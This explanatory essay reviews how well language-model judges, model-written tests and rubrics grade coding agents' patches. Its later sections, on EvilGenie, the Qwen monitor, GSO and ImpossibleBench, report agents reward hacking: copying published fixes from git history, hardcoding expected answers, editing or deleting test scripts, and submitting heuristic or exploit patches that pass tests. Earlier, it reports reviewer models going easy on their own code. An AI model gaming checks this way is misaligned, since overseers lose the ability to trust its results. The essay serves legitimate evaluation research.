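A strong model can often simulate a test it has read. This is useful where setting up a project to run its tests takes a lot of work, but somebody must already have written the tests and a correct patch. The judge is also predicting the test results, even when those results are wrong. According to *SWE-Proof* (2026), which checks code with machine-verified proofs, about a quarter of the patches that pass every hidden test in its tasks are still flawed.

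### Judging a patch with no tests and no reference

A judge usually has neither. Li tested three judges this way on 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 35 versions of one simple coding agent, each running a different model or configuration. The agents' success rates ranged from 20.0% to 77.6%. For the median agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each passed about 66% of the failed patches and wrongly failed 10% and 13% of the successful ones. GPT-6 Sol was stricter, passing 40% of the failed patches and failing 22% of the successful ones. At those rates, if 60 of 100 patches were good, GPT-6 Sol would pass about 47 good ones and 16 bad ones, so about a quarter of the patches it accepted would be faulty.

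Results varied widely around the medians. GPT-6 Sol passed 2% of one agent's failed patches and 69% of another's. All three judges passed a larger share of stronger agents' failed patches, even when Li compared failed patches for the same task. The false-pass rate was 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the better half of the agents than for the worse half. The same pattern also appeared in eight versions of a different agent, OpenHands.

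The obvious explanation is that a strong agent's mistakes are subtler, but unfair tests could produce the same pattern. They probably cause a larger share of a strong agent's failures, and a judge may be right to pass those patches. Li also found that the judges were much more likely to pass a failed patch if few other agents had solved the task. This hints at unfair tests, which should be most common in such tasks, but the tasks may also just be hard to judge. Unfair tests probably account for some of the 40% to 66%, but people would have to review the patches to determine how much.

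A judge that only reads a patch can miss simple bugs. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) describes a Django patch that checks whether a value is in `(True, False)`. Python treats 1 as equal to `True`, so the check wrongly accepts 1. A small judge, Llama 8B, passed the patch in all five of its readings. The researchers then gave it a packet of automatic warnings, including that the patch changed a test file, that the test run had found no tests to run, and that there was a problem with 0 and 1. The judge then rejected the patch all five times, but with packets like this, it also rejected 75.5% of the acceptable patches. The warnings made it stricter but not much better at telling good patches from bad ones, similar to what happened with GPT-4o when Jin and Chen asked it for fixes.

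In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash compared three patches for each SWE-bench Verified task, each written by a different model, and chose the one it judged best instead of passing or failing each patch. The three models solved 76.1% of tasks on average, and choosing correctly every time would have raised this to 84.4%. Gemini's choices reached 78.2%, a quarter of the possible gain and only 1.4 points more than always choosing Claude Opus 4.5's patch. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), a system repeatedly rewrote the instructions for its own code reviewer. Of the reviewers it adopted, only the one that scored highest against known answers passed good patches on DeepSWE more often than bad ones.

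### Twins by the same author

A judge can score well on a mixed set of patches just by recognising which ones come from a weak agent or belong to a difficult task. The benchmark in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gives coding agents 20 consecutive requests on a real Python project and checks the work with hidden tests that the project's developers wrote. Agents completed between 66% and 84% of the requests. To remove clues about the agent and the task, Cuadron and Gupta took 109 wrong implementations from each of ten models and paired each with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request in another attempt.

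All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 implementations, for a total of 21,800 reviews. Reviewers did not know who had written the code. They worked in a copy of the project, could make up to 60 model calls, and could write and run tests before accepting, rejecting or abstaining. A reviewer counts as telling a pair apart only if it accepted the correct version and rejected the wrong one.

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Pairs told apart | Pairs told apart by the reviewer's own tests |
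|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% | 18.8% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 55% | 42% | 12.9% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89% | 3% | 9.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% | 8.6% | 5.8% |
| GPT-6.1 | 42% | 57% | 8.3% | 6.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 4% | 6.7% | 4.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93% | 1% | 6.5% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 2% | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94% | 1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 91% | 1% | 3.7% | 1.8% |

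Overall, the reviewers were right 53% of the time, on a set where half of the code was correct. Tossing a coin for each implementation would tell 25% of pairs apart, more than any of the models did, but it would also get another 25% backwards. The figures for Opus 5.5 imply that it got about 4% backwards, so it had some skill, although it gave both implementations in a pair the same verdict more than three quarters of the time. GPT-6 Astra told 9% of pairs apart and got 7% backwards, which is hardly better than chance.

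The three GPT models were strict and the other seven were lenient, but neither group could tell correct code from its incorrect twin. The older models in Jin and Chen's study mostly rejected too much, while most of the models here accepted nearly everything. Judges evidently don't all lean the same way, and a judge's strictness is a poor guide to whether it can find a fault.

The reviewers judged poorly even when they wrote tests. In 94% to 98% of reviews, the reviewer's tests ran and exercised the code, and counting only those reviews changed no rate by more than two percentage points. Cuadron and Gupta did not include a comparison group that was forbidden to write tests, so the reviewers' accuracy from reading alone is unknown. The test results distinguished fewer twins than the reviewers' verdicts did. Whoever wrote the wrong code had also typically submitted it because it passed their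 own tests, and a reviewer who tests the same obvious behaviour will miss the same fault.

The three GPT models were far more lenient when reviewing their own code. They accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models', and rejected 14% to 34% of their own correct ones, compared with 45% to 61% of other models'. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong code and 75% of other models'. Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 showed smaller differences, and Cuadron and Gupta could not distinguish any difference from chance for the remaining four. Since leniency rose for both correct and incorrect code, models did not seem to understand their own code better than other models' code.

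These pairs are a hard test because every wrong implementation had already got past its author, so the easy mistakes were gone. Some implementations did what the request asked but broke something set up by an earlier request, which a reviewer can catch only by looking beyond the current request. The instructions may also have been incomplete. Models wrote them from the hidden tests, and three models checked that nothing important was missing, but two strong models still failed to solve about a fifth of the requests in up to 16 attempts. If an instruction left out a detail that the tests check, no reviewer could have known which implementation was correct. Even so, this test is closer to how developers would use a judge than Ugare and Chandra's experiment is, because a developer who already had the correct patch would not need the agent's.

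### Having the model write tests instead of a verdict

A test that a model writes can at least be run, saved and inspected. Writing one also forces the model to give a specific input and expected result, which many of the vague rejections in Jin and Chen's study lacked. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such tests work as judges. Coding agents wrote tests for 619 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual and DeepSWE. The researchers ran the tests on 82,579 patches from many different agents, of which 27,749 (34%) had passed the official tests. They had first used a language model and a manual review to drop tasks whose official tests looked too weak or too narrow, and had also dropped tasks whose bugs were easy to reproduce.

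| Agent that wrote the tests | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with no mistakes at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 50% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84% | 62% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86% | 67% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 80% | 41% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74% | 76% | 5.5% |

The last column is the main measure. It counts a set of tests only if they failed on the original bug, passed with the developers' fix, and gave the right verdict on every other patch for the task, about 133 on average. This standard is very strict, and it gets stricter as the researchers collect more patches. The first two columns are more informative. GPT-5.6's tests rejected most of the incorrect patches but also half of the correct ones. The imbalance was larger on the tasks from DeepSWE, where its tests rejected 97% of the incorrect patches and accepted only 34% of the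 correct ones.

Tests written by the same family of models thus look much better here than they did on the twins, probably in large part because the patches differ. Lu and colleagues took theirs from agents of varying strength, so many of the failures may be easy to spot, whereas every wrong twin came from a capable model that succeeded at the same request in another attempt.

The good patches fail because the tests add requirements, the same mistake that occurs in written reviews. One task concerned Caddy, a web server, which failed to start when its `default_bind` setting listed more than one network address. GPT-5.6's tests reproduced the bug and passed with the developers' fix. But they also required an error message if the setting was left empty, which neither the bug report nor the official tests require, so they rejected a correct patch. The tests also ignored the order of the addresses,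 which the official tests check, so they accepted a patch labelled incorrect. The bug report doesn't specify the order, so it is debatable which set of tests was right about that patch.

Cuadron and Gupta found the same excessive strictness in a smaller experiment. Four models wrote tests from the instructions alone, and the human developers' correct code passed only 30% to 56% of the resulting test suites.

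How much a false fail matters depends on what happens after it. Coding agents seem to cope with false fails better than Pan and colleagues' web agents did. Cuadron and Gupta told agents whenever a request had failed the hidden tests and let them attempt a repair. They also rejected some correct work at random, and about 98% of the needless repairs left the code working. When they rejected one correct submission in ten, the share of projects completed fell by at most two percentage points. When they rejected half of them, which is roughly the rate at which GPT-5.6's tests reject correct patches, most of the benefit of the checking disappeared.

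## Judging patches that already pass their tests

Developers can also run the tests first and send a judge only the patches that pass. The judge may then catch wrong patches that the tests missed. It can't restore a good patch that an unfair test rejected, and every good patch it rejects adds a false fail. The judge is therefore worth adding only if it rejects many more bad patches than good ones.

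### Google's corrected rubrics

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, tried this on bugs in Google's own code. The bugs were found by sanitizers, tools that check a running program for faults such as reading a variable before it has a value. Each bug report includes a test that fails because of the bug. Google's repair agent wrote 20 patches for each of 50 bugs, and 504 of the 1,000 patches made the failing test pass. This standard is easier to meet than SWE-bench's, which also includes tests for whether a patch breaks code that worked before.

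The researchers first found that engineers disagreed about which of these patches were good. Three engineers each wrote a rubric, a list of what a valid fix must do, for five bugs and used it to judge 52 patches that had passed. Their verdicts had a Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of only 0.31. When each engineer judged the patches again with a colleague's rubric, the kappa between that person's two sets of verdicts was between 0.35 and 0.49. Two people using the same rubric reached a kappa of 0.53 to 0.84. Much of the disagreement was evidently about what a valid fix should look like, which a shared rubric can settle in advance.

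The Google system has three steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the bug report and the developers' fix, then drafts a rubric with the cause of the bug, the requirements for a fix, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable fixes.
2. An engineer corrects the draft, and a second engineer checks the corrections.
3. Gemini reads the bug report, the patch and the corrected rubric, and answers VALID or INVALID with its reasons. It does not run anything.

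Engineers review the draft rubric once per bug and can then reuse it for any number of patches. They changed 44 of the 50 drafts, mostly by deleting material. In 31 drafts they removed unnecessary requirements, such as a demand for extra comments. In 10 they loosened requirements that only a copy of the developers' fix would meet, the same fault that makes some SWE-bench tests unfair. Nine drafts contained plain errors, such as a wrong diagnosis of the bug. The median correction was 14% of the draft's length. The researchers have not yet measured how much time this saves compared with reviewing the patches by hand.

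Even a good rubric can include preferences that aren't needed to fix the bug. The paper's sample rubric covers a bug in which a new variable in a C++ class never receives a starting value. It requires a patch to give the variable a value, choose the right default, make the change in the right file, and set the value on the line that declares the variable. Setting the value in every constructor (the code that runs when an object is created) would also fix the bug, but it would break the last rule.

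### How well the judge agreed with engineers

Three of the researchers then labelled 115 passing patches for 48 bugs without seeing the judge's verdicts. (The other two bugs had no passing patches.) All three agreed on 81 patches, and they settled the other 34 by discussion. They called 71 of the 115 patches (62%) invalid and the other 44 valid.

The judge accepted 41 of the 44 valid patches and 22 of the 71 invalid ones, for an accuracy of 78% and a kappa of 0.57. Valid patches made up 38% of the full set and 65% of those the judge accepted. This makes the judge a helpful filter, but a team that merged every patch it accepted would still merge about one invalid patch for every two valid ones.

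On the 81 patches that the engineers agreed on from the start, the judge's kappa rose to 0.75 and its precision to 80%. On the full set, individual engineers did better than the judge, with an average kappa of 0.76 against the final labels, but each had helped decide those labels.

The Google researchers also tried giving the judge other material. A common approach is to show it the developers' own patch for comparison.

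| What the judge received | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected rubric | 65% | 93% | 0.57 |
| Uncorrected draft rubric | 60% | 66% | 0.38 |
| Draft rubric written without the template | 51% | 82% | 0.29 |
| Developers' patch, no rubric | 56% | 84% | 0.39 |

The judge did best with the corrected rubrics, and did no better with the uncorrected drafts than with the developers' patch. The researchers say the corrections made the judge more open to alternative fixes and less likely to accept invalid ones. The published figures support only the first claim. They imply that the judge accepted 41 valid patches with the corrected rubrics and 29 with the drafts, but also accepted more invalid patches, 22 instead of 19.

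The comparison also favours the corrected rubrics, because the engineers had used them to label the patches. A judge given only the developers' patch had no information about which of the patch's details the rubric required. The result shows that a model can apply a written standard fairly well. It is weaker evidence that the standard is right, because engineers who had never seen the rubrics might have labelled many of the patches differently.

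### The 219 rejections

When the judge read all 504 patches that had passed the reproduction tests, it rejected 219 of them (43.5%). A model then sorted its explanations into four groups:

- 60.6% of the rejected patches broke a specific requirement in the rubric;
- 26.6% did not address the cause of the bug, for example because they suppressed the sanitizer's warning;
- 7.3% were incomplete, for example because they fixed the fault in one place and left it in another;
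- 5.5% introduced a new problem.

The researchers acknowledge that patches in the largest group might still work. Some of these patches broke rules about coding style or how a program should release memory, while others changed only the test. The other three groups, about 86 patches, mostly concern whether the patch does its job. They make up 17% of the patches that passed, within the range the SWE-bench audits found. Most of the judge's rejections are therefore justified only if the reader accepts the rubric's view of good engineering.

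Some rejections were wrong. In five cases the judge cited compilation errors in patches that had already compiled and passed the test. The rubric said to expect an update to a certain header file, along with the dependencies that file needs, but these patches didn't use the header and so didn't need the dependencies. The system had built and run every patch before the judge read it, so it already had the information that would have prevented the mistake.

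On the labelled patches, the judge was too lenient more often than too strict, unlike most of the models in Jin and Chen's study. Of its 25 errors, 10 came from overlooking a requirement, 9 from misjudging whether to tolerate unnecessary changes, and 6 from unclear rubrics. The engineers had disagreed with one another for much the same reasons, including on 14 of the 22 patches that the judge wrongly passed. Because the judge missed almost a third of the invalid patches, the engineers would probably have rejected more than 43.5% of the full set.

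Rubrics would be far cheaper without the engineers. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, has a strong model explore the project and write a rubric for each task. A second model marks each item pass or fail. Scale Labs found that a lightweight model marked the items nearly as well as a frontier one, and that these rubrics worked better than tests written by an agent. But it used the weighted total to rank several patches for the same task. A rubric with an unnecessary requirement can still rank patches correctly if they all break it, but a pass-or-fail judge would reject them all.

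### FrontierCode: tests, judges and adapted tests

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, combines judges with tests in a benchmark that measures whether a project's maintainer would merge a patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped to build. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote down what they would require of a patch. The benchmark is meant to address the gap that METR measured between passing SWE-bench's tests and being fit to merge.

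The grader uses a program where it can and a language model where it has to:

| What it checks | How it checks | What a language model does |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the patch solves the problem | Hidden tests | Adapts the tests on complex tasks |
| Whether the project still works, builds and meets its style rules | Commands that must finish without an error | Nothing |
| Whether the agent's own tests detect the problem | Runs them on the original code, where they must fail | Nothing |
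| Whether the patch changes only what it should | Limits on which files and how many lines may change | Sometimes checks the place or nature of a change |
| Whether the code is readable and fits the project | A judge reads the patch against a written instruction | Gives a score that must reach a threshold |

The adapted tests are meant for cases like `to_bool`, where the agent picked a different function name. A tool called mutagent uses a model to edit the test set-up or the agent's code until details such as names and error wording match. The tests then run as usual, so the verdict still comes from running the code. While making these edits, the model could accidentally fix a bug in the agent's code or loosen a test that was right to fail. Lu and colleagues at Cognition do not report an error rate for this step.

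The check on the agent's own tests doesn't use a model, but it is easy to satisfy. If a patch adds a new function, any test that calls it will fail on the original code because the function doesn't exist there. A test could therefore meet the criterion without checking anything useful.

Maintainers mark each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. Blockers are problems that would stop them from merging a patch, including incorrect behaviour, poor performance or changes outside the task. Non-blockers include issues such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, it passes with a score weighted by the criteria it meets, which ranges from 70% to 100% in version 2.0, according to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*.

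Under this rule, even a low rate of false fails can give many good patches a score of zero. Suppose a judge decides five blockers for a task and wrongly fails a good patch on each of them 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, 23% of good patches will get zero. With seven such blockers, 30% will. These numbers are hypothetical, because Cognition has not published its judge's error rate.

### The LOG_WARNING task

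One published task, from a C++ project called jsonschema, shows what a blocker can catch that a test would miss. The agent has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds the prefix "warning:" to a message and sends it to standard error, and then use that function for every warning in the project.

For warnings that run over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used `LOG_WARNING()` for the first line and wrote the others directly to `std::cerr`, C++'s standard error stream. The user sees the same text either way, so the patch would pass a test of the program's output. But if a developer later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line of each warning would go to the file and the rest would still go to the screen. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scores zero.

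A score of zero seems harsh for a patch that works today and that a reviewer could fix in a minute. But the instructions asked for the function to handle every warning, and the point of having one is that developers can later change all warnings in one place. It would be normal for a reviewer to ask for a correction before merging. The score reflects that first decision, and the agent gets no chance to revise.

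### Attacks on the rubrics

Before Cognition accepts a task, its author tries to break the rubric. The author first acts as a lazy or dishonest programmer, trying to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution. The author then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference. If it fails, the rubric is too rigid. Devin looks for further ways to cheat. The author also writes four solutions of different quality, aimed at scores from 0 to 100%, to check that the rubric can tell them apart. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher review the result, and the researchers solve a random subset of the tasks themselves.

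This process is more demanding than the one behind SWE-bench and should catch many of the faults that the audits found there. But Cognition has not published a measure of agreement between its grader and maintainers, like Google's kappa. It could have shown maintainers a fresh set of agents' patches, asked which they would merge, and compared their answers with the grader's.

### The 81% claim

Instead, it has published two versions of a comparison with other benchmarks. In one, FrontierCode has an "81% lower false positive rate" than SWE-Bench Pro. In the other, it produces 81% fewer misclassification errors than "other leading benchmarks". The claims differ because a false positive is a false pass, while misclassification also includes false fails. Both figures come from FrontierCode's maker.

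Lu and colleagues at Cognition attribute the result to an "analysis of agent trajectories" but do not say how many runs they analysed or whether people or a model decided which verdicts were correct. It is also unclear what they counted as a correct patch. The LOG_WARNING patch behaves correctly, so its score of zero would be an error if "correct" referred to behaviour, but not if it meant fit to merge.

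SWE-Bench Pro is also easy to improve on, as OpenAI's audit showed a month later. Even a true 81% reduction would not establish Cognition's further claim that FrontierCode gives the most accurate ranking available. A grader that makes few errors can still produce a wrong ranking if those errors favour some models over others, as they did with Li's judges.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail", which would help here. He wants benchmark makers to publish their audit results, the hidden requirements in their tests, their checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on any cleaner subset. Much of this is difficult for Cognition, which keeps its tasks private so that models can't train on them. Artificial Analysis runs version 2.0 itself, with GPT-6 Luna as the judge, but it uses Cognition's tests and rubrics,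 so its results can't be used to check whether those rubrics match what maintainers would merge. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page takes its scores from Cognition's leaderboard.

Cognition also ranks its own model on FrontierCode, with no obvious sign of favouritism. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that SWE-2 scored 50.0% on the main set of version 1.1, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1. On version 2.0, SWE-2 fell to 23.9%, while Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%.

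### Version 2.0 and unstated requirements

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) draws on 55% more projects than version 1.1 and has 43% more blocking criteria. Its reference solutions change 67% more files. Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1. GPT-6 Astra fell from 53.3% on that version to 42.8% on the new one, and Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. The tasks became larger and the grading stricter at the same time, so nobody can tell from the scores alone how much each change contributed to the declines.

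In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, up from 60% in the first version. Cognition reports that its reviews often found subtle faults in the merged code. One agent auditing a task found a security hole, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. Because developers' patches can be wrong, it is risky to give them to a judge as the standard of correctness.

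The new version puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, meaning requirements that an agent should infer from the instructions and the existing code. If the instructions describe a bug in one part of a program and a sister function has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both, and most good engineers would agree with that. But these requirements can look very similar to the hidden requirements that OpenAI lists among the faults of SWE-Bench Pro. The difference is whether the agent could reasonably have worked out what was wanted, and maintainers will judge that differently.

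### How much to leave to fixed programs

Cognition's designers prefer ordinary tests for anything a program can check reliably, as do many others. The Information's *How Companies Are Using Old-School Software to Grade AI Agents* reports on businesses that grade agents with conventional programs. Benchmarks for agents that operate a computer do the same, and *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives OSWorld 2.0 and Agents' Last Exam as examples.

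There are strong reasons to use programs as judges. People can inspect a program to find out why it rejected a patch, and a well-made one gives the same patch the same verdict every time. A program that compiles the code also won't report a compilation error that doesn't exist, as Google's judge did five times. These advantages matter most in training, where an agent makes a huge number of attempts and learns to repeat whatever passes, so it will tend to learn to exploit any weakness in the judge.

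In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026), which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, argues that a grader should be cheap enough to use at scale, reflect what the user wants, and be hard to game. It argues that most graders meet only two of these requirements. Unit tests are cheap and fairly hard to game but cover "only a thin layer of intent". Language-model judges are cheap and cover more of the intent, but a stronger agent can learn to exploit them. Human experts cover the intent and are hard to game, but they cost too much to use at scale.

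A program can check only what someone has specified exactly. In the LOG_WARNING task, a script could search for lines that write to `std::cerr` straight after a warning, but it would miss the same mistake made through a helper function and might flag a line unrelated to the warning. Readability and fit with the rest of a project are harder still to specify. Even a rule that sounds mechanical may require judgment. The Google researchers suggest rejecting every patch that contains unnecessary changes, which would settle many of their disputes, but someone still has to decide which changes were necessary. A limit on the number of changed lines would be easy to program, but it wouldn't measure whether those changes were necessary.

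Leaving out the judge lets more invalid patches through. In Google's labelled set, all 71 invalid patches had passed the reproduction tests, and the judge caught 49 of them. Better tests would have caught some of these, but a patch that merely hides a sanitizer's warning is hard to test for, because a real fix also removes the warning.

A judge can also screen training tasks instead of patches. The Qwen Team used one to remove tasks in advance if their instructions were unclear or their tests didn't match the instructions. The judge could explore the project and run commands. Against human labels, its best version scored an F1 of 0.81 on whether the tests matched the instructions. Training on the remaining tasks improved an agent's results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro and left them about the same on SWE-bench Verified. Mistakes do less harm in this role, since wrongly discarding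 a good task only removes some training data.

For web pages, the team had the judge use the finished page in a browser. An agent could fool judges that only read the source code by writing more of it, but this worked much less well when the judge saw the page in use. So some of the weakness that people attribute to model judges comes from making them guess what a program will do.

The Qwen Team's results are also evidence against relying on tests alone. Its agents learned to pass tests by shortcuts such as looking up the published fix. After the team added the check on task quality and a monitor that read the agents' trajectories, the share of tasks solved by shortcuts fell from 28.57% to 0.56% across three versions of SWE-bench, and the share solved without them rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The team doesn't expect this or any other fixed grader to keep working as agents improve, and argues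 that developers will have to keep rebuilding their graders.

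## Catching agents that cheat the tests: EvilGenie

Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets a high score by exploiting the check instead of doing the task. The Qwen Team's agents did this when they looked up the published fix. Reward hacking is perhaps the best reason to use a judge as well as tests, because a copied fix is correct code that will pass any fair test, and only the trajectory shows where it came from.

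Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, had language models read 3,810 trajectories that had passed their benchmark's checks. In one, an agent working on a SWE-Bench Pro task searched the project's git history (its record of changes), found the developers' fix, displayed it in full and copied it.

The judges examined 49 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5 had both passed. They found reward hacking by Opus 4.7 on 24% of the tasks and by Fable 5 on 73%. They found it much less often in newer models, on 11% of 36 tasks for Fable 5.1 and none of 96 for GPT-6 Astra. Luo and colleagues don't conclude that the newer models are more honest, because the runs differed in whether agents could access the git history and the internet.

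These rates depend on the judges' accuracy. To check it, two of the researchers independently sorted 39 trajectories into legitimate passes, reward hacking and passes undeserved for some other reason. They agreed on 31, and the judges' labels matched theirs on all 31. But this comparison leaves out the other eight trajectories, which were probably the hardest to classify.

### How EvilGenie works

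In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared a judge with other ways of detecting reward hacking. They gave 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, to three agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

For each problem, the agent gets a folder with the problem statement, a template for its solution, a file of test inputs with the expected answers, and a script that runs the tests. It has ten minutes and can read or change any of these files, so cheating is easy. Before the run, the researchers remove a random 30% of the tests, up to ten, and don't tell the agent that these held-out tests exist.

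They then look for cheating in three ways:

- The held-out tests flag a solution that passes every visible test but fails at least one hidden one.
- A file check flags any change to the test files, including deleting them.
- A judge reads the problem statement and the final solution file, and decides whether the solution is reward hacking, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. (It also gives a confidence score, to which a user could apply a threshold.)

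The judge's input includes neither the tests nor the trajectory, so it can't detect whether the agent edited a test file or determine where a correct solution came from.

Gabor and colleagues found three kinds of bad behaviour. The first is hardcoding, where the program contains the expected answers or reads them from the test file. On one problem, an agent can hardly pass any other way. The problem gives a number N and asks for two numbers, A and M, such that N is the smallest positive n for which Aⁿ − 1 is a multiple of M. When N is 1, any A is correct if M is 1, but the test accepts only A = 20250126 and M = 1. The researchers call a problem ambiguous if its tests reject valid answers or contradict the instructions. They found nine ambiguous problems and report them separately from the other 145.

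The second kind is changing the tests. After an attempt to run the testing script failed, Gemini CLI edited the script and removed the time limit. Its solution was correct and would have passed the original script, but Gabor and colleagues still count the edit as reward hacking. In five other runs, Gemini CLI deleted the testing script after its solution had passed, apparently to tidy up. The researchers class these deletions as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking.

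The third is a heuristic solution, which works on many inputs but doesn't solve the problem in general. In one case, Claude Code wrote a program that searched every possibility when n was 3 or less and printed 0 for anything larger, with a comment that most large test cases "likely have answer 0". Gabor and colleagues don't call this reward hacking either, since it could be an honest best effort. The distinction hardly matters for a pass-or-fail grader, because the program is wrong either way.

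### What each detector caught

On the unambiguous problems, the GPT-5 judge raised one false alarm and missed no known case of reward hacking. All the judges did worse on the nine ambiguous problems. Across both groups, GPT-5 missed 2 of 12 known cases and raised three false alarms in 308 runs.

Both misses involved a problem whose test was wrong. The answer must consist of positive integers, but the test expects 3 and 0 for the input 27. The agent added special logic to produce that wrong answer. A judge that can't see the test may take this for an ordinary mistake.

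The held-out tests had a more mixed record. The table gives counts, calculated from the published percentages, for the 145 unambiguous problems. "Bad" covers all three kinds of behaviour, including the deleted scripts.

| Agent | Solutions that passed the visible tests | Bad ones caught by held-out tests | Bad ones missed | Legitimate ones flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 70 | 4 | 3 | 2 of 63 |
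| Codex | 114 | 1 | 0 | 1 of 113 |
| Gemini CLI | 92 | 0 | 6 | 1 of 86 |

Seven of Claude Code's 70 solutions that passed the visible tests were bad. One was reward hacking and six were heuristics. The held-out tests caught four of the seven and flagged two legitimate attempts. The three they missed were heuristics that happened to work on every test. Because the researchers drew the held-out tests at random from the original set, any kind of input missing from that set was missing from the held-out tests too.

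The two legitimate attempts were sound but slow programs that ran out of time on a large hidden test. They are false alarms if the question is whether the agent cheated, but a grader would be right to fail them, because a program that is too slow counts as wrong in a programming contest.

Gemini CLI's six misses are the edited script and the five deleted scripts. The code in all six cases passed every test, so held-out tests could not have caught them, but the file check did.

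### Did the judge beat the held-out tests?

Gabor and colleagues conclude that the judge is highly effective in unambiguous cases and that adding held-out tests improves detection only a little. They then used GPT-5 as the only judge, with no held-out tests, to compare the reward-hacking rates of a larger group of models.

Twelve positive cases are very little evidence for that choice. The tables for Codex and Claude Code actually add up to 11, with only four on unambiguous problems. A judge that missed a third of all reward hacking would still catch all four about a fifth of the time.

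A grader also did not need the judge to reject those four solutions, because two failed the visible tests and the other two failed the held-out tests. On unambiguous problems, the judge's only advantage over the tests as a grader was on Claude Code's three heuristics.

The researchers know about those three because a judge flagged them. They reviewed 27 cases by hand: those that any detector had flagged as possible reward hacking, plus solutions that GPT-5 had called heuristics and that passed every test. They spot-checked some of the rest and assumed the others were clean. This skews the comparison. A bad solution that passes the held-out tests counts as a miss for the tests if a judge flags it, but if no judge does, it usually counts as legitimate and no miss is recorded for the tests or the judges.

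Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when doctors give the definitive examination mainly to patients whose first test was positive. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that the first test then appears to catch a larger share of sick patients than it does.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 hypothetical patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, 75 of those have a biopsy, and 50 of the 75 have the disease. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of the 40 have the disease. Among patients with a biopsy, the scan detects 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. But if the disease is as common in each whole group as in its biopsied patients, about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and 50 of the 400 with normal scans have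 it. The scan then detects about 67 of 117 cases, or 57%.

The correction works poorly when checkers find very few misses. If 2 of the 40 biopsies had found disease, the corrected figure would be 77%, and if only 1 had, it would be 87%. If none had, it would be 100%, no matter how many unchecked patients had the disease. Checkers likewise found no misses by the EvilGenie judge on unambiguous problems.

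On those problems, Claude Code and Codex produced 173 solutions that passed every test and that the researchers counted as legitimate. If four of them were actually reward hacks, the judge's detection rate would fall from 100% to 50%. Gabor and colleagues think a bad solution is unlikely to pass all the tests and also get past the judges. That is convincing for hardcoding, because memorised answers don't help with inputs the agent hasn't seen, but less so for heuristics. Three heuristic solutions are already known to have passed every test, and a subtler one might also fool the judges.

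EvilGenie shows that a judge can find bad solutions that held-out tests miss, but not how many bad solutions the judge misses. It therefore can't establish that judges are better than held-out tests, and it gives little reason to drop those tests when they are available.

Developers can introduce the same bias when they tune a judge. GSO is a benchmark in which agents try to make real software run faster. According to *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, GSO's developers had GPT-5 examine each patch several times and took a majority vote. They found that 18% of attempts were exploits that passed the correctness tests.

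One patch was supposed to check whether a list of row numbers was consecutive, but it looked only at the first, middle and last numbers. It would accept 0, 1, 2, 7, 4 and return the wrong rows, and no test covered such a list. A careful reader can catch this flaw. But the developers improved their judge by checking hundreds of hacks it had flagged, which helps remove false alarms but provides very little information about what the judge misses.

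### Tasks that can be passed only by cheating

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) can reveal cheats that every detector misses. It uses a model to alter the tests so that they contradict the instructions. For example, if a function should return 2 for a certain input, the altered test passes only if it returns 3. Agents can see the tests, but they are told to follow the written specification and to stop if a test is wrong. A solution that passes must have violated the specification, whether or not a judge notices.

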